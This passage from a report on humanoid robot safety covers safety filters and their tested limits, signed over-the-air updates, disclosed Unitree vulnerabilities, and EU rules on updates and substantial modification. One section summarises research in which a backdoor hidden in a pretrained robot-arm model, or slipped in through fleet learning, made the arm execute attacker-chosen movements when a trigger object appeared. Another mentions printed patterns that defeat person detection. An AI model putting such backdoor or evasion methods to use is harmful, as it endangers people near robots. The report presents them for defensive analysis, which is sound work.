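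The calculation depends on the measured distance. Suppose the camera reports that a person is 50 centimetres away when they are really 35 centimetres away. The filter then allows 0.6 metres a second, when the correct limit is 0.3, and the hand stops 5 centimetres from the person instead of 20. If the error were more than 20 centimetres, the hand could touch them even though the filter had worked as designed.

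The person's movement also matters. If they walk towards the hand at 1.6 metres a second when it is 0.5 metres away, the hand has to retreat at 1 metre a second to satisfy the condition. If the robot cannot retreat that fast, because a shelf is behind it or the movement would tip it over, no command satisfies the condition. Hobbs and colleagues warn more generally that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real machine deviates significantly from that model.

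### Filters on two real humanoids

In 2026 two teams reported filters running on full-size humanoids. Neither tested the filter with a person in the robot's way.

*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter on a Unitree H1 whose learned controller already took some limits into account in training. The controller issued commands 40 times a second. The filter checked them 400 times a second against limits on joint position, joint speed and motor torque, and for collisions between the robot's own body parts. With the filter, violations fell from 10.04 a second to 0.80.

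Nearly all of that improvement came from motor torque, where violations fell from 8.97 a second to zero. Joint-speed violations fell only from 1.05 to 0.80, and in another variant of the filter they rose to 1.32. Both variants removed every violation in simulation, so those that remained on the real robot probably came from errors in the filter's model of it. The maker's data file was wrong about the H1's mass by more than 8 kilograms, over a tenth of its weight, and the researchers could correct this only approximately. They show that a bounded error of this kind lets the robot go slightly past a limit.

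In a simulated test, researchers commanded the robot to walk very fast. Without the filter, every run ended when the robot exceeded a joint limit or collided with itself. With the filter, it did neither, but it fell in every run, typically after about three seconds. When the researchers let unfiltered runs continue past the violations, the robot stayed up for about as long as with the filter. The filter protected the machine but didn't improve its balance, and a person standing nearby would have been in as much danger as before.

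On simulated uneven ground, the limits sometimes contradicted one another, so no command satisfied them all. This happened at a rate of about 5% with one variant and about 11% with the other. The team tried damping the joints until a solution existed again, or letting the learned controller's commands through with only the torque capped. The formal guarantee does not apply in either case.

The strongest support in this paper for a version-independent layer is that the researchers applied the same method to H1 walking controllers and to a Kinova robot arm controller trained by someone else, without retraining any of them. They did tune the filter's settings for each robot. When the arm started from an unfamiliar position, the unfiltered controller exceeded a joint limit and triggered a shutdown, and the filter prevented this.

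Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, addressed the model error directly. They worked with TOCABI, a research humanoid about 1.8 metres tall that weighed 102 kilograms on a scale and 96 in the control model. They added a term that makes the condition stricter:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h + (1/ε) × (size of the gradient of h)²

The gradient measures how strongly the command affects h. In the earlier example, if the filter sets the hand's speed directly, the gradient has size 1. With ε (epsilon) at 10, the speed limit half a metre from the person falls from 0.6 to 0.5 metres a second, and the hand stops 25 centimetres away instead of 20. The extra margin allows for errors in the model, and a smaller ε makes the margin larger.

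In one experiment, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset steered TOCABI's hands to move paper cups past a small box, and deliberately or not, steered the right hand towards the box several times. With ε at 30, the filter kept the hand clear in all four attempts. With ε at 50, it failed in all three, and the spheres representing the hand and the box in its calculations overlapped by up to 8 centimetres. A remote update could change ε as easily as a speed limit.

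The settings also affect how smoothly the robot moves. Hobbs and colleagues associate abrupt switching between commands mainly with Simplex designs and recommend filters as the smoother option, whereas Jäger and colleagues list such switching as a drawback of filters. Lee and colleagues' simulations suggest that a filter can behave either way, depending on its settings. Their filter worked smoothly at moderate values of α, but at high values the hands jittered near the limit and collisions returned.

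The obstacle was easy to locate in the experiment because the team had attached printed QR markers to it, which a person in a warehouse would not have. Lee and colleagues write that, even with this method, the robot may lose its balance when it encounters an unexpected floor height or friction.

### A shield that stopped the robot

A fixed layer can prevent nearly all violations in a safety test while stopping the robot from completing its tasks. Qin and colleagues built a shield that checked every command to their simulated arms. They injected unsafe commands in 50 episodes of each of six tasks, with the shield on and off. With the shield on, violations fell by 98 to 100% on five tasks and by 34.9% on the sixth, but the arms completed none of the tasks.

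The shield was supposed to make small corrections, such as slowing a movement that was too fast. It also had a forbidden zone, 10 centimetres square, which the code widened by 8 centimetres on every side. This made a 26-centimetre square in the middle of the area where the arm had to work. Whenever the arm entered that square, the shield replaced the whole command with zeros. It did this to between 75% and 100% of all commands, so the arm hardly moved and had little chance to break a rule.

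The zero success rate on its own is weak evidence that the shield was stopping the arm. Untrained controllers drove four of the six tasks, and the arm failed five of the six even with the shield off. On the sixth, success fell from 2% to 0%, a difference of one episode in 50. The share of discarded commands is much stronger evidence.

The researchers missed the problem at first because their original test counted violations, blocked commands and computing time, but not completed tasks. That test also had an error: the shield read the arm's position from a data field that the simulator never filled, used zero instead, and so treated the arm as permanently inside the forbidden zone. Supplying the real position did not help, because the zone was still in the way. The figure for the sixth task was low for a different reason, which is that the task used two arms and the shield monitored only one.

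Qin and colleagues conclude that an acceptance test has to show both that the safety mechanism acts and that the robot still works. They recommend replaying a movement known to be good before trying any attacks, and checking that the shield receives the same position the robot reports. Muraccioli and colleagues tested both requirements on their robot arm. They compared its path during ordinary reaching with and without the filter, and the filter's effect stayed within a half-millimetre margin.

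After each remote update, the maker has to test again whether the robot can still do its job with the safety layer in place, even if the layer hasn't changed. Suppose an update teaches a warehouse robot to reach 10 centimetres deeper into shelves, and the layer blocks one reach in five because the arm comes too close to the frame. Nobody is in danger, but the customer will complain, and the quickest fix is to loosen the limit for every robot. On a walking robot, the layer could also cause a fall by replacing a command with zeros.

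Other designs make such paralysis less likely. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a design for driverless cars, sends the violated limit back to the learned software and requests a new action that respects it. It switches to the trusted action only if the new one also fails the check. *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) presents a supervisor for a robot arm. The specification it enforces includes reaching the goal, so an arm that stands still would not satisfy it. The supervisor works with any method of learning the movement, but its proof assumes that disturbances and measurement errors stay within stated bounds.

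### NVIDIA Halos and Agility's detection of people

Industrial designs use the same separation on a larger scale. In June 2026 NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, a package of computer hardware, software and inspection services developed from its safety system for driverless cars. Its central component is the "safety island", a processor on the same chip as the main computer but with its own power, clock and connections. Engineers can use it for safety functions up to SIL 3, which is roughly equivalent to performance level e. The neural networks run on the main part of the chip, so if they crash, the island can still send a stop signal.

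One of NVIDIA's designs uses cameras mounted in the building. A learned vision system finds people and vehicles in the images, and a program combines the reports from several cameras and discards late ones. The island then applies fixed rules to stop the robot, change its speed or switch off some of its onboard protection. A separate monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and unfamiliar conditions such as dimmed lights. If it finds any, the robot's own safety functions come back on.

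NVIDIA's example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Its onboard sensors detect the trailer walls as obstacles, which makes it crawl or stop. The system mutes those sensors while cameras show nobody in the loading area, so the forklift works at full speed, and turns them back on when a worker steps in. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept.

The case for a fixed safety layer assumes that the learned vision system cannot switch off the layer's protection, but muting allows it to. If the cameras can only trigger extra stops, missing a worker leaves the forklift as safe as it would be without them, whereas if they can mute the onboard sensors, the same mistake removes protection that would otherwise have worked. The monitor for unfamiliar images might not help, because a worker crouching behind a pallet can be hard to detect even in a clear picture.

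Agility is the first company to build on Halos, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (2026). It is putting NVIDIA's chip and software into its own system for detecting people around Digit. NVIDIA's inspection lab will check the safety software, the AI components and the protection against cyberattacks before an independent certifier does. The lab is accredited, but NVIDIA also sells the platform, and it says that partners do not have to reassess the parts it has assessed. The independent certifier therefore has to examine most closely how Agility uses those parts.

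### When the detector itself changes

The safety island's high grade covers the processor that applies the rules, but not the neural network that detects people. If the network misses someone, the island applies its rules correctly and lets the robot continue. The filter in the earlier example has the same weakness, since it imposes no limit near a person the camera has missed.

Bansal and colleagues write that certification standards prohibit safety layers from using output that engineers cannot verify, such as that of a neural network. Their design builds on an earlier one, Perception Simplex, which uses a classical algorithm on lidar data (distances measured by laser). Geometry shows which obstacles it is certain to detect:

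height of the obstacle ≥ k × distance + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 metres, the algorithm would be certain to detect anything at least 30 centimetres high at 10 metres. It would be certain to detect a person lying on the floor, 25 centimetres high, only within 7.5 metres. A maker can calculate a safe maximum speed from such a limit, which remote updates to the learned software do not change.

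However, the algorithm can detect an object but not identify it, and its only response is a full stop. A car can avoid everything solid, but a warehouse humanoid has to touch boxes and shelves while avoiding people, so it could not work if it stopped for every object. Makers therefore have a strong reason to use learned detection, which lacks the geometric guarantee.

Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use learned information under formally stated conditions. The clearest case is information that is independent of the task the layer guards. Lane markings, for example, can help the layer decide whether an obstacle is in the car's path, because misreading the lanes does not cause errors in detecting obstacles. For a humanoid, a learned map of the aisles might qualify, but learned detection of people would not, because that is the task the layer guards.

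If the maker still uses learned detection as a safety function, each new version of the detector needs its own evidence. Showing performance level d by trials alone takes roughly three million hours without a dangerous failure, and the count would restart with every retraining. A laser scanner with a known failure rate can remove most of this need for new evidence, provided the learned detector can only make the robot more cautious. While the robot walks, the scanner might stop it whenever anything enters a zone close to its body, and the detector could make it slow down or sit earlier. People would still be less protected while the robot handles boxes, because the scanner's zone has to shrink or switch off for the robot to reach them.

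The maker would also have to recheck any monitor that flags unfamiliar images, because what counts as unfamiliar depends on the detector's training data. Retraining the detector on images from a new warehouse changes what the monitor should flag.

A safety layer counts as fixed only if everything it relies on stays the same. The table lists updates that do not change the layer's own code.

| Remote update | What the maker has to check again |
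|---|---|
| New weights for the learned controller | Whether the layer now blocks ordinary work |
| Higher load limit | The mass and braking figures in the layer's model |
| New camera calibration | The measured distances to people |
| New motor firmware | Whether the motors still follow a corrected command as quickly |
| New value of α or ε | The margins, the smoothness and the ability to finish tasks |
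| New detector of people | Missed people, delays and the monitor for unfamiliar images |

### Hot tea, fear and the wrong pills

Even a perfect filter protects only against the hazards its designers wrote into h. A robot can carry a cup of hot tea towards a patient at a permitted speed, stop at the permitted distance and still spill it. Engineers could add a limit on how far the cup tilts, but the limit should apply to hot tea and not to an empty cup, and information about the cup's contents would come from the learned vision system.

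Fear is hard for a fixed safety layer to prevent. A humanoid frightened a woman in Macau without touching her, so a filter based on distance and force would have detected nothing wrong. Such a filter would also miss a robot gently handing someone the wrong medicine.

In care work, a layer that always keeps the hand 20 centimetres away from people would prevent the robot from helping someone put on a coat. The layer needs a separate mode that allows contact and limits force instead of distance, and something has to decide when to use it. If the learned planner decides, an update to the planner can change when each limit applies, even though the layer is the same.

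Ando's *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* distinguishes several kinds of safety. Semantic safety concerns whether the intended outcome is dangerous, and operational safety concerns whether a given robot is allowed to do a given job at a given site. Checks on the movement itself and physical limits such as emergency stops come below these. Ando argues that existing standards do not by themselves resolve semantic hazards or provide safety cases for updated models.

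Ando's remedy is to make the learned model submit each action as a structured proposal instead of a command. The proposal would state the aim, the conditions that must hold, the limits on speed and force, an expiry time such as half a second, the fallback, and whether a person has to approve it. Software outside the model would then accept, change or reject it. The weakness is that the model fills in many of the fields. If it mistook one bottle for another, it would submit a proposal that was correct except for the name of the bottle.

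### The case for narrow guarantees

Defenders of fixed layers can accept all of this and reply that preventing the worst physical outcomes is still very valuable. Hobbs and colleagues present such layers as a way to increase confidence in a system, though the main controller still needs to earn some confidence itself. The F-16 system, for example, kept the aircraft from hitting the ground even though it could not tell whether the pilot was attacking the right target.

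A limit can reduce harm even when its inputs are wrong. Suppose the camera in the earlier example overstates the distance to a motionless person by 30 centimetres. The hand can then touch them, but the filter will have slowed it to 0.2 metres a second by the time it does. An unfiltered hand moving at 2 metres a second would have a hundred times the kinetic energy. The filter slows the hand whether the cause is a misheard instruction, a jailbreak or a badly trained update, as long as the detector reports the person at all.

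Engineers can also turn some hazards of meaning into physical ones by changing the equipment. Sha gives the example of a pump that lets a patient press a button for more painkiller. Nobody can verify the patient's judgement, so the pump has to prevent an overdose. A care home could similarly give the robot a locked dispenser that releases only the prescribed pills at the prescribed time. The robot could not then pick up the wrong bottle, though it might still give the pills to the wrong resident.

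The case for a fixed safety layer is least convincing for falls, which may be the most serious danger a walking humanoid poses to someone beside it. Neither of the filters tested on real humanoids guarantees balance. A fixed layer can reduce this risk only indirectly, by keeping people out of the area where the robot could land or by making the robot sit before they enter. Both depend on detecting the person in time.

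## How are updates protected from tampering?

The channel that delivers a new learned controller can often also replace the safety layer that is meant to stay fixed. Whoever controls that channel can change the behaviour of a whole fleet at once. A careful maker tries a new version on a few robots first, but an attacker has no reason to, so the first sign of an attack could be every robot misbehaving on the same day.

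In February 2026 an engineer trying to steer a DJI vacuum cleaner with a games controller gained control of 6,700 of them around the world through a weakness in the company's servers, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. The engineer told the company. No major attack on humanoids had been publicly documented when Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) reviewed the security research on them in *SoK*. But their list of threats includes stolen signing keys and tampering during the software build, either of which could let an attacker send a fleet a malicious update that appears genuine.

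### Several keys instead of one

Makers protect updates with digital signatures. The maker keeps a private key secret, and each robot leaves the factory with the matching public key. To sign a file, the maker computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The robot computes the hash of the file it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. The check fails if anyone has altered even one of 10 million weights.

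If updates are signed with a single key, anyone who steals it can sign any update. The Update Framework, an open specification that grew out of research into security flaws in Linux software installers, reduces this risk by dividing the signing among four roles, each with its own keys.

| Role | What it signs | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys to trust for the other roles | Continued trust in a stolen key |
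| Targets | The hash and size of each file that may be installed | Installing a file the maker never approved |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current target lists | Mixing parts of different releases |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot, renewed regularly | Passing off old information as current |

The timestamp key has to be on a connected server because a program uses it automatically. The keys used to approve which files a robot may install must stay offline, for example in a safe.

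Each role can also require several signatures. Suppose each of three keys has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, and a release needs signatures from any two. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief can sign a release falls from 1% with a single key to about 0.03%. The maker can also lose one key and still send updates. Most of the benefit disappears if all three keys are on laptops in the same office.

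### Uptane's two lists

Uptane adapts this design to cars, which contain many small computers. A humanoid is similar, with a main computer and a drive for each motor. The Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) explains that earlier systems could either tailor updates to each vehicle or withstand a break-in, but not both. Tailoring requires a server that signs updates automatically, and an attacker who breaks into that server can use its key.

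Uptane has two repositories. The image repository uses offline keys and lists every available update for every computer in every vehicle. The director repository uses online keys and specifies what each vehicle should install. A computer that carries out the full check installs a file only if both repositories list it. An attacker who took over the director could choose among genuine releases but could not add a new one.

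A robot maker would also use the director to select the few robots that receive a staged release first. An attacker who broke into the director could still cause harm, for example by sending every robot the version still on trial, or sending a care home the version meant for warehouses. To guard against this, the offline list would have to state which robots and which kind of work each file is for.

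Small processors may lack the speed or memory for the full check, so Uptane lets them check only the director's list. Uptane's *Best Practices* warns that someone with the director's key and access to the vehicle's internal network could then make these processors install malicious software. On a humanoid, the motor drives are the parts most likely to need this partial check, and their firmware controls the force in every joint.

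### From download to first step

The robot checks the signed lists, then downloads the file and compares its hash and size with the listed values. The installer receives the file only after these checks pass. The installer writes the new version into a second storage slot, so the robot can go back to the old version if the new one fails to start or fails its self-test.

The robot also has to refuse old versions. An old release still has a valid signature, but it may contain a security hole that the maker has since closed. The Update Framework therefore numbers its lists, and a robot rejects any list older than the latest it has seen. This makes it harder to return a fleet to an earlier controller, because the maker has to sign a new, higher-numbered list that includes the old file. The holders of the offline keys must be available to do this, even at night. Switching back to the second slot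 is faster, but the version there may have the hole that the update closed. A maker that ships a security fix has to decide when to block the old slot, because the robot cannot switch back quickly once it is blocked.

An attacker can also block all messages. No signature scheme can prevent that, but the robot can detect that its timestamp has expired. The framework lets the maker decide how the robot responds. A warehouse robot could reasonably stop taking jobs after a few days without a valid timestamp, but a care robot that stopped during every internet failure would leave residents without help.

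Checks at installation don't protect against later changes to the files. Surve and colleagues describe two further defences. With secure boot, the processor checks a signature each time it starts, and operating-system tools can stop an unsigned model from running. A security chip can also hold the keys, which added only kilobytes to each update in one published design.

Finally, each on-board computer sends the maker a signed report of the version it is running. The maker compares these reports with what the director ordered to find robots that missed an update or are running software the maker never sent. An attacker in full control of a computer could make it sign a false report, unless a separate chip measures the software and holds the signing key.

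These protections depend on signatures that nobody can forge. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. A joint statement with two other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Stern (2026) lists two methods, LMS and XMSS, approved specifically for signing software and firmware on US national security systems because they should withstand quantum computers. Robot makers need to choose a method early because, although they can replace most keys remotely, the key that secure boot relies on may be permanently set in the processor at the factory.

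### What a signature does not prove

A signature shows that the holder of a key approved this exact file, but it does not verify what the file does. The Update Framework treats every file as opaque, so a signed, retrained balance controller would pass every check even if it made the robot fall twice as often.

The maker may also sign a harmful model without knowing it. Surve and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers hid a backdoor in a pretrained model that controlled a robot arm. The arm worked normally until a particular object came into view, then made the movements the researchers had chosen. A maker that built on such a model could sign and release it without finding the backdoor if the object never appeared in testing.

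Attackers can also tamper with a model through fleet learning. In a second experiment that Surve and colleagues cite, many participants trained a shared model, and one malicious participant replaced it with a backdoored version that was just as accurate. A promotion gate based on success rates would not have blocked it.

Signatures can tie a file to its test results. The Update Framework allows extra information in the signed list of files, so a maker could include the hash of the test report and the conditions it covered, and require the test team's signature. A robot would then reject a controller that the test team had not signed. People would still have to judge whether the tests were good enough.

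### What researchers found in shipped humanoids

Most published findings concern Unitree robots, largely because they are cheap and easy to buy. In September 2025 two security researchers, Makris and Finisterre, disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of several Unitree models, including the G1 and H1 humanoids. The flaw let a person nearby take full control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others in range. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that an attacker could also stop a robot from accepting new firmware without its owner noticing. Unitree's fix might then never reach that robot. The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September it said it had completed most of the fixes.

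The same month, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, reported that the G1 sent sensor and status data to remote servers every 300 seconds without telling its operator, but they called its security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found that every robot used the same login credentials, so anyone who extracted them from one robot had them for all. Giving each robot its own credentials would limit such a theft to one machine.

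In February 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reported that outsiders could alter Unitree's firmware packages and the robots would still trust them. Unitree had encrypted the packages, but outsiders could obtain the key material. The flaw appeared to affect all the company's current products. At the time, no one had publicly documented a way to install an altered package without the owner's knowledge.

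In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme described two more flaws, this time in the G1 EDU, either of which could give an attacker full control of the computer that runs the robot's movement. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that the attacker could then replace the onboard AI models or disable collision detection. Neither action would require a forged update, so checks matter every time the robot starts, as well as at installation.

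Unitree fixed the part of the problem in its cloud service in July, before Laflamme published. The robot's own software took longer to fix. On 28 August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm any fixed version. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released one on 1 September, though Laflamme has not checked it. Laflamme praised the company's quick response, a clear improvement on 2025.

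Other robots have similar problems. Modern Robotics & A.I. also describes a database of publicly disclosed flaws, opened in December 2026 by a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference. Only about half of its robot records (127 of 255) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of its AI software records.

### Scoring three robots

Surve and colleagues scored three robots in 2025 on how well their defences cover 39 known types of attack. Agility's Digit scored 79.5%, Unitree's G1 EDU 48.9%, and Pepper, SoftBank's social robot, 39.9%. For each attack, they multiplied how well a defence could work by how fully the maker had implemented it, then combined the defences:

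coverage = 1 − (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × …

Here e₁ and e₂ are the results for the first and second defences. If signed updates could stop 75% of attempts but the maker had only half implemented them, e₁ would be 0.375. If e₂ were 0.5, coverage would be about 69%. The final score averages the coverage of all relevant attacks, giving more weight to the more likely and more harmful ones.

The formula assumes that defences fail independently. If signed updates and secure boot relied on the same stolen key, both would fail and the true coverage would be lower. The scores also come from public documents, not from attempts to break into the robots, so a maker that documents its defences well may score better. Surve and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank robots with different abilities, because a simple robot can score well by lacking vulnerable parts.

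### Patching quickly, testing slowly

A security hole needs a patch within days, because attackers can start using it as soon as they know about it, but a change in behaviour needs weeks of evidence, or about two months in the earlier example of ten canary robots. When the robot-arm maker Universal Robots released a patch in 2026 for a flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* pointed out that the patch does nothing until someone installs it. A maker that put such a patch in the same package as a retrained gait would have to leave the hole open for two months or release the gait without enough testing.

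Security fixes should ship separately from controller updates. A security release changes the network software or operating system and leaves the model weights, calibration and limits alone. Matching hashes in the signed list confirm that those files have not changed, so most of the evidence about the controller still applies.

Timing is the main exception. Surve and colleagues cite an experiment in which tiny delays on a shared processor made a research humanoid's balance loop miss its deadlines, and the robot fell. A patch that makes the robot check every internal message also uses processor time, so the maker still needs to run a short test. For example, the maker could replay recorded sensor data to confirm that the software produces the same commands on time, then have the robot walk for several hours. This takes a day or two instead of weeks.

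The Update Framework lets a maker limit each signing key to certain files, so the key for urgent network patches could not approve new weights for the AI controller. Malicious code with full control of the operating system might still alter the controller, so safety functions are better placed on a separate processor that checks its own updates.

Some fixes, like the ownership check that Unitree added to its cloud service, require no change to the robot, but others necessarily change its behaviour. Surve and colleagues describe printed patterns that stop a vision system from detecting the person wearing them. If the maker retrains the detector to fix this, the new version needs the full set of tests, and until it passes, the maker can limit the robot to areas without people. For flaws in wireless connections, Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn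 Bluetooth off.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to provide security updates separately from feature updates where technically feasible. It covers most products with software and a network connection, including robots, and its full requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay, distribute updates securely, and support a product for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. The Act also favours automatic installation by default, with an option to postpone. A care robot would need that option while it is supporting someone. The Machinery Regulation separately governs whether an update also needs a new safety approval.

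Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours, whether or not they have a patch. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month.

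According to TechTarget, "actively exploited" means that attackers have used the flaw in the real world, and severe incidents include putting malicious code into a product. A tampered update that reached customers' robots would therefore be reportable. A flaw that a researcher demonstrated only on their own robots, as Laflamme did, would not be reportable on that basis alone.

Makers must keep reporting after they stop supporting a product, but their obligation to handle vulnerabilities ends with the support period, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026). A maker could learn that someone had taken over a care home's humanoid past its support period, report it within a day, and have no obligation under the Act to send a patch.

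## When does an update need a new approval?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act can require a maker to send out a security update without delay, but other laws determine whether that update needs a new safety approval, and they seldom require one. In the EU, from January 2027, the answer will depend largely on whether the maker planned the change before it sold the robot. The United States has no general approval for robots before sale, so there is no approval for an update to invalidate unless the robot is a medical device. China is still writing most of its standards.

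### Standards written for other machines

Makers usually show that a robot is safe by following a published standard, but none covers a robot that falls over when it loses power. BSI, the British standards body, describes the gap in a notice about new work. ISO 10218 (industrial robots) does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, ISO 3691-4 (driverless industrial trucks) excludes machines that must balance actively, and ISO 13482 (personal-care robots) does not cover industrial sites.

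The international standards body ISO published a much longer edition of ISO 10218 in 2025. According to Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*, its main change is that engineers now assess a "collaborative application" instead of a "collaborative robot". An application includes the robot, its task, its workspace and the people around it, so a maker can no longer call an arm collaborative merely because its joints limit their force. If an update teaches a robot to carry sheets of glass as well as baskets, the old assessment does not cover the glass, however well the maker tested the update. The company that installed the robot has to assess the new application, and it may not know about the update.

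ISO 13482 dates from 2014. Public consultation on a revised draft closed in November 2024, but iTeh Standards' *Safety requirements for service robots* still lists the new edition as unpublished. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, objects that the revision covers hazard identification and risk assessment but sets no limits and proposes no test methods. Lee also objects that it has no means of enforcement, but this is a weaker point because regulators and customers normally enforce standards. The missing tests are a serious problem for updates, because without an agreed test and pass mark, a maker cannot show in terms an outsider would accept that a new version is as safe as the previous one.

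Lee adds that a committee must choose whose gait and reactions count as normal. Older adults, often the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard.

ISO 25785-1 will be the first standard for robots that balance actively. By mid-2026 it had reached the committee-draft stage, in which national experts comment on a draft, according to ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, expects publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. That is 36 months after the project's approval, which Franklin considers fast for a project with more than 120 experts from 17 countries. Robot Today's forecast of 2026 or 2027 is out of date. Work on a parallel European version began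 in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

Even the finished standard will not cover most humanoids. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it does not cover homes, shopping streets or stages. Fewer than a fifth of new humanoids go to factories and warehouses. The standard also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. *The Future of Humanoid Standards* (Prather, 2025) lists emotional influence and untrained users among the risks that existing standards overlook, and an industrial standard will do little to address them.

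### The EU Machinery Regulation

On 20 January 2027 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. Before selling a machine, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the machine meets the legal safety requirements, and attach the CE mark. If the machine follows a harmonised standard, a European standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Otherwise the maker must show directly that the machine meets the requirements.

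One of those requirements is that a machine must be stable enough not to fall during any action involving it. No walking robot can guarantee that. Where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the regulation requires only that the maker come as close to it as possible. ISO 25785-1 will appear at least 16 months after the regulation takes effect. Until then, each maker of a walking humanoid will have to make its own case that its robot comes close enough.

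The regulation does not cover all humanoids. It excludes machinery specially designed for military or police purposes, which would probably include a robot like NORINCO's Fuxi, and research machines in temporary laboratory use. It also excludes household appliances that come under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is plainly an appliance, but it is much less clear whether a 20,000-dollar humanoid that folds laundry is one. If it is, the modification rules below do not apply to it.

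Robots sold before 20 January 2027 must comply with the old directive, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). A substantial modification after that date would probably bring such a robot under the new regulation.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Under the old directive, makers and their consultants had to judge for themselves which upgrades needed a new CE mark, according to Murphy (2026), in *Machine head*. The European Union's new regulation defines the threshold. A change is a substantial modification only if it meets all four of these conditions:

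- Someone makes the change, by physical or digital means, after the machine has gone on sale or entered service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety, by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either added guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or additional measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength.

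A remote update always meets the first condition. Three examples show how much depends on the others.

Suppose a security patch closes a hole in the robot's wireless connection and leaves the model weights, calibration and limits unchanged. It creates no new hazard and needs no new guard, so it is not a substantial modification even if nobody planned it. If the patch slowed the balance loop and made the robot stumble, it would increase a risk, but the maker would presumably correct the patch instead of adding protective measures, so the fourth condition would still not be met.

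**A retrained grasping skill.** A new version that picks up boxes more reliably probably reduces risk, because the robot drops fewer of them. If the same retraining also lets the robot pick up kitchen knives, it creates a new hazard. The maker might then make the robot hold the blade downwards and move slowly. These protective measures are neither guards nor measures for stability, so the update would probably still not need a new approval. A regulator might disagree if the robot needed a new sensor to recognise people near the knife.

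**A higher walking speed.** Suppose an update raises the limit from 0.5 to 1 metre a second. The robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, takes 0.2 seconds to react, and has to stop before it meets a person who is walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second. At the old speed it needs 0.7 seconds to stop, and the gap closes by

0.7 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5² / 2 ≈ 1.3 metres

At the new speed it needs 1.2 seconds, and the gap closes by

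1.2 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 1 + 1² / 2 ≈ 2.6 metres

If the robot's laser scanner cannot detect people beyond 2 metres, the maker has to add another scanner and change the safety controller to process its signals, which meets the fourth condition. If the scanner can already reach 4 metres, the maker only has to enlarge a zone in the settings, without adding anything. The same update could therefore be a substantial modification for a robot with the shorter-range scanner but not for an otherwise identical robot with the longer-range one. The update might still count as a substantial modification under the stability wording, because a robot that walks faster may need a new way of recovering its balance.

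| Update | Higher risk? | Protection of the kind the law names? | Substantial if nobody planned it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | No | No | No |
| Better grasp of boxes | No | No | No |
| Ability to pick up knives | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Twice the walking speed | Yes | Depends on the scanner and the balance controller | Possibly |

### What counts as planned

Even the update that makes the robot walk faster needs no new assessment if the manufacturer foresaw or planned it, and the regulation does not define either word. A manufacturer could argue that it planned every update because it told buyers from the start that the robot would improve. On that reading, a manufacturer's own updates would almost never need a new assessment, and the rule would apply mainly to changes made by others.

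The rest of the European Union's text supports a stricter reading. A machine's "lifetime" includes digital modifications that the manufacturer foresaw, and the manufacturer must aim to eliminate risk throughout it. The original risk assessment must also cover hazards that were foreseeable at the time of sale as part of the intended evolution of self-evolving behaviour. A manufacturer that claims to have foreseen a speed of 1 metre a second should therefore have assessed the robot at that speed before selling the first one. A promise of "new abilities" would not be enough, because nobody can assess the risks of an unspecified ability.

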